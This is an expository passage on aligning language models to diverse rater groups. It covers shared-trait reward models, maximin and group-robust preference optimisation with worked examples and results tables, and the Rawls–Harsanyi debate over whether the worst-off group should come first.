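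They also show that the trade-off can be reduced if all raters judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each, because everyone's data can then help to learn the qualities. Suppose a language model describes each response by 4,096 numbers, and there are 100 raters. A separate linear reward model for each rater would take 409,600 parameters in total. With ten shared qualities, it would take 40,960 parameters to define the qualities and 1,000 for the raters' weights, about a tenth as many in total.

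The error then has two parts. One shrinks with data from all raters, while the other shrinks only with the rater's own data, because other people's choices can't show how that rater weighs the qualities. The proof also assumes that raters' weights are diverse enough to cover all the qualities, since data from the other raters doesn't help in learning a quality that only one rater cares about.

### Sharing data between groups

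*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) applies this idea to groups. It first repeats a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which most simulated raters want positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. With separate reward models, the trained policy served the minority less well as the minority's share of the data shrank. The two groups fared similarly only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data.

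Their alternative writes each group's reward as

r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B·w_u⟩

where φ(x, y) is the language model's numerical description of a prompt and response, and the angle brackets stand for a weighted sum. The matrix B defines K shared traits and is the same for all groups. The vector w_u contains group u's weights on those traits, which are never negative and add up to one. In practice, this adds one shared layer to the reward model, followed by a separate output for each group.

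The theoretical case rests on two error bounds. With N_u comparisons from group u and N in total, and leaving out a small correction term, they scale as follows:

- separate reward models: error proportional to 1/√N_u
- shared traits: error proportional to 1/√N

For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the second rate is ten times smaller. But the second bound seems too optimistic because, taken literally, it would cover a group with a single recorded choice, and one choice isn't enough to determine how that group weighs the traits. Park and colleagues' bound is more believable because part of it depends on a rater's own data. Sharing should still help a small group, since learning a few weights takes less data than learning a whole reward model.

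Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the mathematics task, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to a Socratic style of guiding questions. Both methods then trained the policy by the maximin rule.

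The table gives the minority's average score under its true reward. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's response scored higher under that same reward than the response of a reference policy trained on the true rewards. The reference policy scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority share | Film score, separate | Film score, shared | Maths score, separate | Maths score, shared | Maths win rate, separate | Maths win rate, shared |
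|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

On film reviews, sharing helped the minority at every size, and most when the minority was smallest. Win rates were also higher with sharing at every size, by 0.8 to 7.5 points. On mathematics, sharing was far better for minorities of up to 10%, but separate models were better at 15% and 20%. This roughly fits the trade-off, since a group with enough data of its own no longer needs the others' data, and having to describe its tastes in shared terms then makes its model worse.

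Some of the mathematics results don't fit that explanation. Separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although they had more data to learn from. With sharing, the minority's score fell from 0.31 to 0.27 as its proportion of the data grew, when it should have risen or stayed level. Chance differences between training runs may be responsible, so the fivefold gap in win rates at 5% is probably not typical.

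The extended version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), suggests that separate models did better for larger minorities by doing worse for the majority. With a 20% minority, the majority scored lower with separate models (0.52 compared with 0.60), but with a 15% minority it scored slightly higher (0.54 compared with 0.53).

A poor reward model for a small group can hurt everyone. When the minority supplied only 1% of the film-review data, the majority's average score was 0.45 with separate models and 0.69 with shared traits. This is probably because maximin training optimizes the reward model of whichever group seems worst off. If that model is unreliable, the policy learns to write reviews that neither group likes.

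Sharing did less for a minority that was not the worst-off group. The extended version includes a dialogue test in which the minority cared only about helpfulness, and the majority gave 70% of the weight to harmlessness. Sharing raised the minority's win rate from 33% to 34% at a 1% share and from 30% to 32% at a 10% share. The majority's average score fell in both cases, from −0.12 to −0.33 and from −0.22 to −0.24.

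The number of shared traits also affects the results. For film reviews, 32 traits gave the minority its highest scores, but two gave the best balance between the groups, so the reported results use two. The researchers could compare these numbers because they had written the groups' true rewards themselves. With real raters, a developer would have to choose the number of traits by how well the reward models predict held-out choices, and a 1% minority would provide few such choices.

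In all these experiments, the developer also knows which group each rater belongs to. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a clustering algorithm could assign raters to groups instead. But it would have to identify the smallest groups from very little data, before the shared traits could help those groups.

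## How does maximin training work, and what did it achieve?

Once a developer has a reward model for each group, they can use the maximin rule as a training objective for a single policy. Chakraborty and colleagues did this in 2024, after clustering raters into groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* calls their method the de facto framework for fairness between groups, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among several that make the aggregation rule explicit and adds that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

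### The objective and the training loop

Training looks for the policy that maximises

minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))]

Here rᵤ is the reward model of group u, and the minimum is the average reward of whichever group does worst under the policy. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group does worst. Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so a group with 5% of the raters counts as much as one with 95%.

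The training loop repeats three steps.

1. Sample responses from the current policy and score them with every group's reward model.
2. Find the group with the lowest average score.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

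In the running example, suppose the policy starts by giving X, Y and Z a third of the time each. Group A's average reward is 4.67 and group B's is 2.67, so the loop trains for B, and Y becomes more common. Z soon disappears, because both groups prefer Y to it. If X's share of the remaining responses is p, group A gets 4 + 6p and group B gets 5 − 4p, so both get 4.6 when p = 0.1. When X's share is above 10%, B is worse off and the next update favours Y, and when it is below 10%, A is worse off and the update favours X.

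Ignoring the KL penalty, the maximin solution is therefore 10% X and 90% Y. A policy that always gave the same response would do best to choose Y, which would give the worst-off group 4. Language models already sample their responses, so a policy can mix X and Y on a single prompt. The objective also averages over prompts, so a policy could get the same result by giving group A its favourite kind of answer on one prompt in ten.

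The loop may not converge to this point. If the updates are too large, the policy keeps swinging from one side of it to the other. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, note that closely related alternating methods do not always converge.

### Maximin as a choice of group weights

The same problem has a second form, which shows what the loop is really searching for. Give each group a weight wᵤ, with no weight below zero and all of them adding up to one. The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average that anyone can form from them, so the maximin objective equals

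max over π of min over w of { Σᵤ wᵤ E[rᵤ] − β · E[KL] }

A classic theorem about two-player games allows the maximum and the minimum to be swapped. Finding the best policy for any fixed weights is then ordinary RLHF with the single reward Σᵤ wᵤrᵤ. Maximin training therefore amounts to ordinary RLHF with the weights that make the best achievable score as low as possible.

Here is the search for those weights in the running example, without the KL penalty.

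| Weight on A | Weight on B | Weighted reward of X | Weighted reward of Y | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

The lowest value in the last column is 4.6, the same as before. The row with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is the utilitarian rule. Maximin reverses those weights here, but only by coincidence, because its weights depend on the rewards and not on the groups' sizes. When the policy moves from Y to X, A gains 6 points and B loses 4, so weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B balance the two (0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4). If each update in the loop moves the policy in proportion to such differences, about 40% of the updates near the solution will be for A and 60% for B.

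At these weights X and Y tie, so the weighted reward alone doesn't determine how often to give each, but adding the KL penalty does. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response a third of the time, the best weights are about 0.19 for A and 0.81 for B. The policy gives X 10% of the time, Y 86% and Z 4%, and each group gets 4.48. Group A needs less weight than before because the KL penalty already pulls the policy towards giving X more often.

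Huang and colleagues give a formula for the best achievable score at any weights:

D(w) = β · Eₓ[ log E_{y∼π₀}[ exp( Σᵤ wᵤrᵤ(x, y) / β ) ] ]

D is convex, so it has no false minima, and it has only one variable per group. Its value depends on the reference model's responses, which the developer can sample and score once. The developer can then minimise D on an ordinary computer and train the policy a single time, instead of switching between groups throughout training. But when β is small, a few high-scoring samples dominate the average inside the logarithm, so the estimate needs many responses per prompt.

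Huang and colleagues tested this approach on a different problem with a similar structure, which was to make a chatbot more helpful while requiring a minimum gain in safety. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained eight models, each with a different weight on safety. The predicted safety gain fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the measured gain for six of the models, and just below it for the other two. They left applying the approach to maximin training for future work.

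### Why one group is usually not enough

The best weights do not always fall on a single group, although Huang and colleagues state in their remarks on that application that they do. If they did, a developer could pick the group with the lowest value of D and train on its reward alone.

In a simple example, two groups rate two responses. One group gives them rewards of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. β is 1, and the reference model produces each response half the time. With equal weights, both responses have a weighted reward of 0.5, and D is 0.50. With all the weight on either group, D is log((e + 1)/2), or 0.62. Equal weights are better because they give the lower D. A model trained for one group alone would produce that group's preferred response 73% of the time and give the other group an average reward of 0.27, whereas equal weights would give both groups 0.5.

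For a fixed policy, the lowest weighted average of the groups' rewards puts all its weight on the worst-off group. But the policy changes with the weights, and once training has helped that group enough, another becomes the worst off. At the solution, every group with a positive weight has the same reward, and every other group has at least as much.

Training for a single group is enough only if that group is still the worst off under the policy that suits it best. That can happen when one group's rewards are low for every response, although this may depend on an arbitrary constant in the group's reward model. It doesn't happen in the running example. The single-group shortcut would choose B, for which D is 3.97, compared with 8.90 for A. Training for B alone would leave A with a reward of 3.9, compared with 4.5 under the true maximin policy.

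*SharedRep-RLHF* relies on a similar idea. It identifies the worst-off group as the one whose own best policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly over responses. The extra data needed to enforce the maximin objective grows in proportion to 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap between the groups' entropies, so halving a small gap would multiply the data requirement by 16. In the example with two responses, the entropies are equal, so Δ is zero and the formula gives no finite limit on the extra data needed.

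### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate maximin training with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. It concerns a group's alignment gap. To find the gap, take the KL-penalised reward the group would get from a policy trained on its own reward model, and subtract what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled one. Their theorem states that

gap ≥ λ / (64β²L) · ε(1 − η) / D²

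As in the bound on the pooled model's parameters, η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and D is a limit on the size of the features. The new term λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is zero if the responses don't vary in some direction. The other new term, L, equals 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policies give to any response.

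The formula gives a larger gap for groups that are more distinctive or smaller. Size matters less than the word "minority" suggests, because 1 − η is 0.5 for a group with half the raters and 0.9 for a group with a tenth of them. The proof also defines the minority as the group whose choices differ most from the others', so the minority could in principle be the largest group.

Most of the conclusion follows from the definitions. Substituting the formula for the best policy into the alignment gap gives an exact result:

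gap = β · E[KL(π_pooled ‖ πᵤ)]

where πᵤ is the best policy for group u alone. This divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. So a group loses something whenever it has to share a policy that isn't the one it would have chosen, and no assumption about features is needed to show it.

The same holds for any shared policy, including the maximin one. The alignment gaps below are for the running example, with β = 1 and an even reference model.

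| Policy | Gap for group A | Gap for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pooled reward model | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Trained by the maximin rule | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Maximin training moves the loss from one group to the other, and here it also increases the total loss. The theorem is a good argument for giving different groups different models, but not for choosing maximin over pooling when everyone has to share one.

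The size of the bound is also unreliable. The derivation leaves out the terms that make each policy's probabilities add up to one. Its last step uses ε(1 − η) where it should use the square, which makes the bound too large because ε(1 − η) is less than 1. It also assumes that a single reward model can reproduce the pool's vote shares exactly, which the pooled model in the running example cannot do. Even a corrected bound would give little information about real language models, because it shrinks with c and the probability of any particular answer of several hundred words is minuscule.

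### Results with simulated raters

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. 80% of the preference data favored the more positive review, and the other 20% favored the shorter one. A sentiment classifier and a length rule stood in for the raters. The policy trained on the pooled reward model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The maximin policy wrote positive, short reviews.

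This shows that the loop can recover a preference that pooling ignores, but the case was easy because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other cared about. A short, positive review pleased everybody, whereas no response would do so in the running example.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the three pairs of opposed groups described earlier, simulated by GPT-4. Chakraborty and colleagues compared each trained policy with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged which response better suited each group. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference to that group. The group listed first in each pair was the majority in the 10:1 data.

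| Group | Maximin | Pooled, 1:1 data | Pooled, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school level | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| PhD level | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Maximin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the pooled model trained on 10:1 data, and the majority also did slightly better. Pooled training left all three minorities with win rates below 50%, so by this measure the starting model would have served them better.

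However, the maximin policy seems to have had better data, because the clustering algorithm learned its reward models from training raters split evenly between the two groups. The fair comparison is therefore with the pooled model trained at 1:1. Against that model, maximin's advantage falls from 14.9 points to 8.0 for the PhD-level group, and to 2.0 and 2.9 points for the informative and unfriendly groups. Much of the apparent benefit came from balancing the data, which a developer who knows the groups can do with ordinary pooled training by giving each group's comparisons the same total weight.

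The remaining differences from the balanced model are small compared with the uncertainty. A win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the differences is convincing by itself. All six point in the same direction, which is some evidence that they are real, but they aren't independent, because each policy serves two groups and the groups share the same prompts.

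GPT-4 also supplied the preferences and judged the results. A policy could win by learning what GPT-4 thinks a PhD student would like, which may differ from what PhD students like. And because the maximin policy apparently never had to learn from a 10:1 split, this experiment doesn't show how well the method protects a small minority. Later tests by Mukherjee and colleagues are better evidence on that point. In those tests, the method served small minorities poorly when the reward models for those minorities had little data.

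### Group robust training without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a worst-case rule without fitting a reward model. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on raters' choices in one step. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, usually refers to group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm.

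DPO works because the best policy and the reward determine each other. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Putting this expression into the logistic loss makes the constant cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. The loss for a comparison becomes

−log σ(β · h), where h = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

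h measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, h is log 4, or about 1.39.

Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues compute the average separately for each group and minimise the largest one. Rather than jump between groups, their algorithm gives each group a weight αᵍ and adjusts the weights gradually. At every step it draws a comparison from the data, computes the loss, and updates the weight of the group it came from:

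αᵍ ← αᵍ · exp(step size × loss × N/Nᵍ)

It then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the policy with a step proportional to αᵍ · N/Nᵍ, where N is the total number of comparisons and Nᵍ is the number from that group. The ratio N/Nᵍ compensates for the algorithm drawing a small group's comparisons less often.

Groups with high losses gain weight over time. Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights, and their average losses stay at 0.7 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, after each group's loss has been applied to its weight 20 times at full scale, the ratio between the weights is e^(0.1 × 20 × 0.2), or about 1.5, so the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. In practice, the extra weight should lower the first group's loss and slow the shift. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps if the loss is convex, as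 it is when the developer trains only the last layer of a language model.

A pure worst-case objective can sacrifice a lot of average performance for a small gain to one group. To limit this, they propose a mixture of the two:

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ · (largest group loss)

Setting χ to 0 gives average training, and setting it to 1 gives worst-case training. With two groups weighted equally in the average and χ = 0.5, each group's total weight stays between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper leaves open how to choose χ for a given application.

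### Separate answers instead of a compromise

Group robust preference optimisation is also described as a "worst-case" method, but unlike maximin training, it includes the group's name in the prompt. In the main experiment, for instance, each prompt asks for the opinion of people in a named country. The policy can therefore learn a different answer for each group, and no group has to compromise.

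Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for a known reward, the same policy is best under both their worst-case objective and the ordinary one. In the running example, a policy that knows who is asking would mostly give X to group A and Y to group B under either objective. The group weights matter only because real training is imperfect. Data is limited, and some groups' preferences are harder for the model to learn than others. The method is meant to spread the resulting errors fairly. It doesn't determine which answer to give when A and B must receive the same one.

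The synthetic experiments used two groups with opposite tastes, linear rewards and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80% of the data, the adaptive weights did little better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Their advantage was much larger when one group's choices were also harder to learn. In some further tests, however, a robust version of a related method had a lower worst-group loss than the ordinary version but chose worse actions, so a lower loss did not always mean a higher reward.

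To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with (h − 1/(2β))². IPO pushes h towards a fixed value, whereas DPO can keep increasing it when each pair has only one recorded winner.

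Averaged over five training runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed. It gave more weight to the two groups that started out worst. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, while India and China had only 376 and 309. In that case, the groups the model performed worst on were not those with the least data. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to the base model.

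The labels came from real people's opinions but removed the disagreement within each country. A question that divided Egyptians 51 to 49 produced the same kind of label as one on which nearly all agreed. The experiment tests whether a model can learn five national majorities, and people who disagree with their country's majority have no influence on it.

### Neglected groups and noisy groups

Giving more weight to the group with the highest loss makes sense if more training can lower that loss. But some of the loss can't be lowered, because even a perfect model of a group can't reliably predict careless choices or choices between responses that the group likes almost equally.

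The running example shows this effect even when the Bradley–Terry model is the only simplification. Suppose the policy has learned both groups' preferences perfectly and the data covers all three pairs equally. The average loss is still 0.04 for group A and 0.29 for group B. Group B's loss is higher because its preferences are milder, especially between X and Z, where its members choose Z only 73% of the time. A worst-case objective would keep adding weight to group B even though the policy has nothing left to learn about its preferences.

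Label noise can also make worst-case training ignore the small group it is supposed to protect. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed this in *Focus on the Common Good* with simple classifiers. They trained on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Even a model that has learned the true rule has an average training loss of about 0.50 on the noisy group. That group's loss stayed above the others', so the worst-case method trained on it alone.

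Their alternative trains mostly on whichever group's update most reduces the average loss across all groups. In this test, it lowered the worst group's loss on clean test data from 0.35 to 0.25. This is a good way to handle noise, but it is risky when groups genuinely disagree. If two groups want one thing and a third wants the opposite, an update for the third group raises the other groups' losses, so the method would give the third group little weight.

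Another remedy is to subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) points out that standard worst-group training omits this step. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve for that group, and the developer minimises the largest regret instead of the largest loss. In the case above, both groups' regrets would be zero, and neither would need more weight. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) traces the approach to work by Agarwal and Zhang in 2022 and proposes another method that adapts to unknown noise levels.

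It is hard to know how low a group's loss could go. A developer can estimate this by training a separate model for each group, but the estimate will be poor for a small group. Theory for group robust training with noisy labels is advancing, though still for very simple models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for training a single artificial neuron, with error within a constant factor of the best possible under the worst weighting of groups. The algorithm can also penalise group weights that are far from equal, which limits one noisy group's influence on training.

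A simpler check for a large model is to give a group extra weight and see whether its loss falls on comparisons held out of training. If it does, the model had more to learn about that group. In the survey experiment the worst group's test loss did fall, so at least part of that loss came from giving the group too little weight. If the loss doesn't fall, asking some of the group's raters the same questions again would show whether they contradict themselves or the model is failing to learn a consistent preference.

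## Should the worst-off group come first?

In the running example, the utilitarian rule gives group A a reward of 10 and group B a reward of 1, while the maximin rule gives each group 4.6. Switching to maximin takes 5.4 points from each member of A and adds 3.6 for each member of B. Philosophers and economists have argued about such trade-offs since the 1950s, mostly over how to distribute income and opportunities.

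### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

The best-known argument for giving the worst-off priority comes from the philosopher John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people agreeing on the basic rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know their class, their talents or even their own idea of a good life, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic rights. The second, the difference principle, allows inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular.

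People behind the veil could instead agree to maximise total satisfaction. But then society might sacrifice the prospects of any of them, and Rawls thinks nobody has a reason to accept a lasting loss merely because others gain more. A person can sensibly accept a painful treatment now for better health later because the same person gets the benefit, but a benefit to somebody else doesn't make up for the pain. In the running example, A's extra 5.4 points under the utilitarian rule don't make up for B's loss.

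The maximin rule is a way of choosing under uncertainty by comparing the worst possible result of each option. Rawls did not recommend it for everyday decisions. It suits cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options might have intolerable results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle.

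### Harsanyi's argument for the average

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone chooses for a whole society, knowing they have an equal chance of being any of its members. If they maximise their expected utility, they will choose whatever gives the highest average. In the running example, they have a 60% chance of belonging to A and a 40% chance of belonging to B, so X is worth 6.4 to them and Y 4.4.

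*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) also proves a theorem that doesn't need the veil. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents a simple version with three premises.

1. Each person evaluates gambles by expected utility, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
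2. The collective ranking evaluates gambles in the same way.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the collective ranking does too, and if someone also finds it better, it ranks higher. This premise is called ex-ante Pareto.

From these it follows that the collective value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities. To see why, let V(a, b) be the collective value of giving Ann a utility of a and Bob a utility of b, with V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Each person faces the same odds in both tosses, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. The second premise turns this into an equation:

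½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

Therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When only Ann's result varies, the collective ranking must match hers, so V(a, 0) is a constant times a. Likewise, V(0, b) is a constant times b. The theorem doesn't determine these constants, or weights. To make them equal, we have to add a premise of impartiality, that it doesn't matter which person has which level of well-being. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people, where the weights are also undetermined.

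Any rule that isn't a weighted sum with fixed weights must violate one of the premises. Maximin training violates the second. A mix of 10% X and 90% Y gives the worst-off group 4.6, more than X alone (1) or Y alone (4), but under expected utility theory a gamble can't be better than its best result. Taking the minimum for each response separately violates the third premise instead, because it chooses the compromise on every prompt even when alternating between divisive answers would give both groups more on average.

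Some critics reject the second premise for this reason. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for something two people want can be fairer than handing it to one of them. The premise is even weaker for language models, because someone who asks a model thousands of questions receives both kinds of answer, so for that user the mix is a way of sharing and hardly a gamble.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem by comparing an outcome where two people each have 5 units of well-being with one where one person has 10 and the other has none. If utility equals well-being, the two outcomes have the same total utility. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has the higher total, 4.5 to 3.2. The theorem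 then supports prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. The square root also describes a person who avoids gambles with their own well-being, so the theorem links the right attitude toward inequality with the right attitude toward risk. Mongin (1994) argues that at least one of Sen's main objections can be answered, though several questions of interpretation remain.

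Bradley–Terry reward models estimate rewards from how consistently raters choose one response over another, without asking them about gambles. A developer who cites Harsanyi to justify averaging these rewards is also assuming that they are on the same scale as utilities derived from choices between gambles.

### What maximin can give up

Harsanyi (1975) sharply criticized Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*. In the paper's opening example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should take the dull job, however safe the flight, and for the same reason should never cross a street.

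The moral examples are harder to dismiss. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. With the drug, the first patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle, as Harsanyi reads it, requires giving the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. It would also require funding an extremely expensive treatment that slightly helped one severely disabled person, no matter how many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

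Suppose response P gives the majority a reward of 100 and the minority 3.9, while response Q gives both groups 4. Maximin picks Q, even though each member of the majority gets 96 points less than under P and each member of the minority gets only 0.1 more. It would pick Q even if the minority were a single rater. Mixing the two responses doesn't help, because any use of P lowers the minimum.

Harsanyi reports that Rawls knew of such implications and defended them by Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi replies that denying someone a resource is different from using them. He adds that if favoring one person's great need over another's trivial need treated the second person merely as a means, favoring the trivial need would be worse. Rawls had also warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, while the important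 question is which theory is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi accepts this for minor details, but these examples challenge the basic principle. They also concern exactly the cases where the two theories disagree, since in most ordinary situations both lead to much the same choices.

Harsanyi also objects that choosing as if one were certain to be the worst-off person amounts to giving that possibility a probability of one, or nearly so, which he thinks is unjustified. Rawls avoided probabilities because people behind the veil have no evidence about them. A developer usually has some evidence, because the raters' choices and identities show roughly how large each group is. In this respect, rater data is closer to Harsanyi's version of the thought experiment than to Rawls's.

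### Leximin and Hammond's equity condition

Maximin also treats policies as equally good whenever the worst-off group does equally well under each, a technical flaw that its supporters accept. If one policy gives two groups 4 and 5 and another gives them 4 and 9, the minimum is 4 both times, so maximin ranks them equally even though the second is better for one group and worse for neither. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. Harsanyi notes that Rawls prefers this version where the difference principle has to be more specific.

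In the 1970s the economist Peter Hammond and others showed exactly what leximin assumes. Suppose a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes depends only on how well off people are, and satisfies these conditions:

- **Strong Pareto.** An outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping who gets which reward makes no difference.
- **Hammond's equity condition.** Two outcomes differ for only two people, and one of them is worse off than the other in both. If they prefer different outcomes, the one that the worse-off person prefers is at least as good.

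Leximin is the only such ranking. The argument is short for one member of each group in the running example. X gives them 10 and 1, and Y gives them 4 and 5. By anonymity, Y is as good as an outcome that gives them 5 and 4. An outcome that gives them 4.5 and 3.5 is at least as good as X by Hammond's condition, because the second person is worse off than the first in both outcomes and prefers this one to X. By strong Pareto, 5 and 4 is better than 4.5 and 3.5, so Y is better than X.

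The theorem's case for leximin rests almost entirely on Hammond's condition, which ignores how much each person gains or loses. Under a milder principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving a point from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the first stays ahead. Under Hammond's condition, such a transfer is an improvement even if the first person loses 1,000 points and the second gains a hundredth of a point. Anyone persuaded by Harsanyi's examples should reject this condition, and without it the theorem doesn't support leximin.

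Leximin is also awkward to train on. No single score can represent it, because even a tiny change in the lowest reward outweighs any change in the others. A developer would have to maximise the lowest group's reward, hold it there, and then maximise the next-lowest group's.

### From the average to the minimum

Between the average and the minimum lies a whole family of rules, the power means. If group u has a share wᵤ of the raters and a positive average reward Rᵤ under the policy, the power mean with exponent p is

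Mₚ = (Σᵤ wᵤ · Rᵤᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low rewards count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. At p = 0, the formula is defined as a limit, the geometric mean. Maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising Nash welfare with groups weighted by size.

The exponent p determines how much one person can lose for the sake of another's gain. For small changes, a point for someone with a reward of 1 is worth 10^(1 − p) points for someone with a reward of 10. The last column of the table gives this number, and the other columns show the best mix of X and Y in the running example, without the KL penalty.

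| Exponent p | Share of X | Group A | Group B | Average across raters | Points at 10 worth one point at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 8.9 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 48% | 6.9 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 10 |
| −1 | 29% | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 100 |
| −4 | 18% | 5.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 100,000 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 10% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | no limit |

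Seen this way, a developer who finds 10 points a fair price but 100,000 absurd has already ruled out maximin.

Park and colleagues propose a similar family that uses exponentials instead of powers. Its formula is (1/α) · log of the average of e^(αr), which is the ordinary average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward doesn't change its choices, whereas a power mean's choices stay the same when everyone's reward is multiplied by the same positive constant. They say the family satisfies six conditions from social choice theory, including the Pigou–Dalton principle, but that principle holds only when α is zero or negative, because a positive α favours unequal outcomes.

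### Nash welfare in the running example

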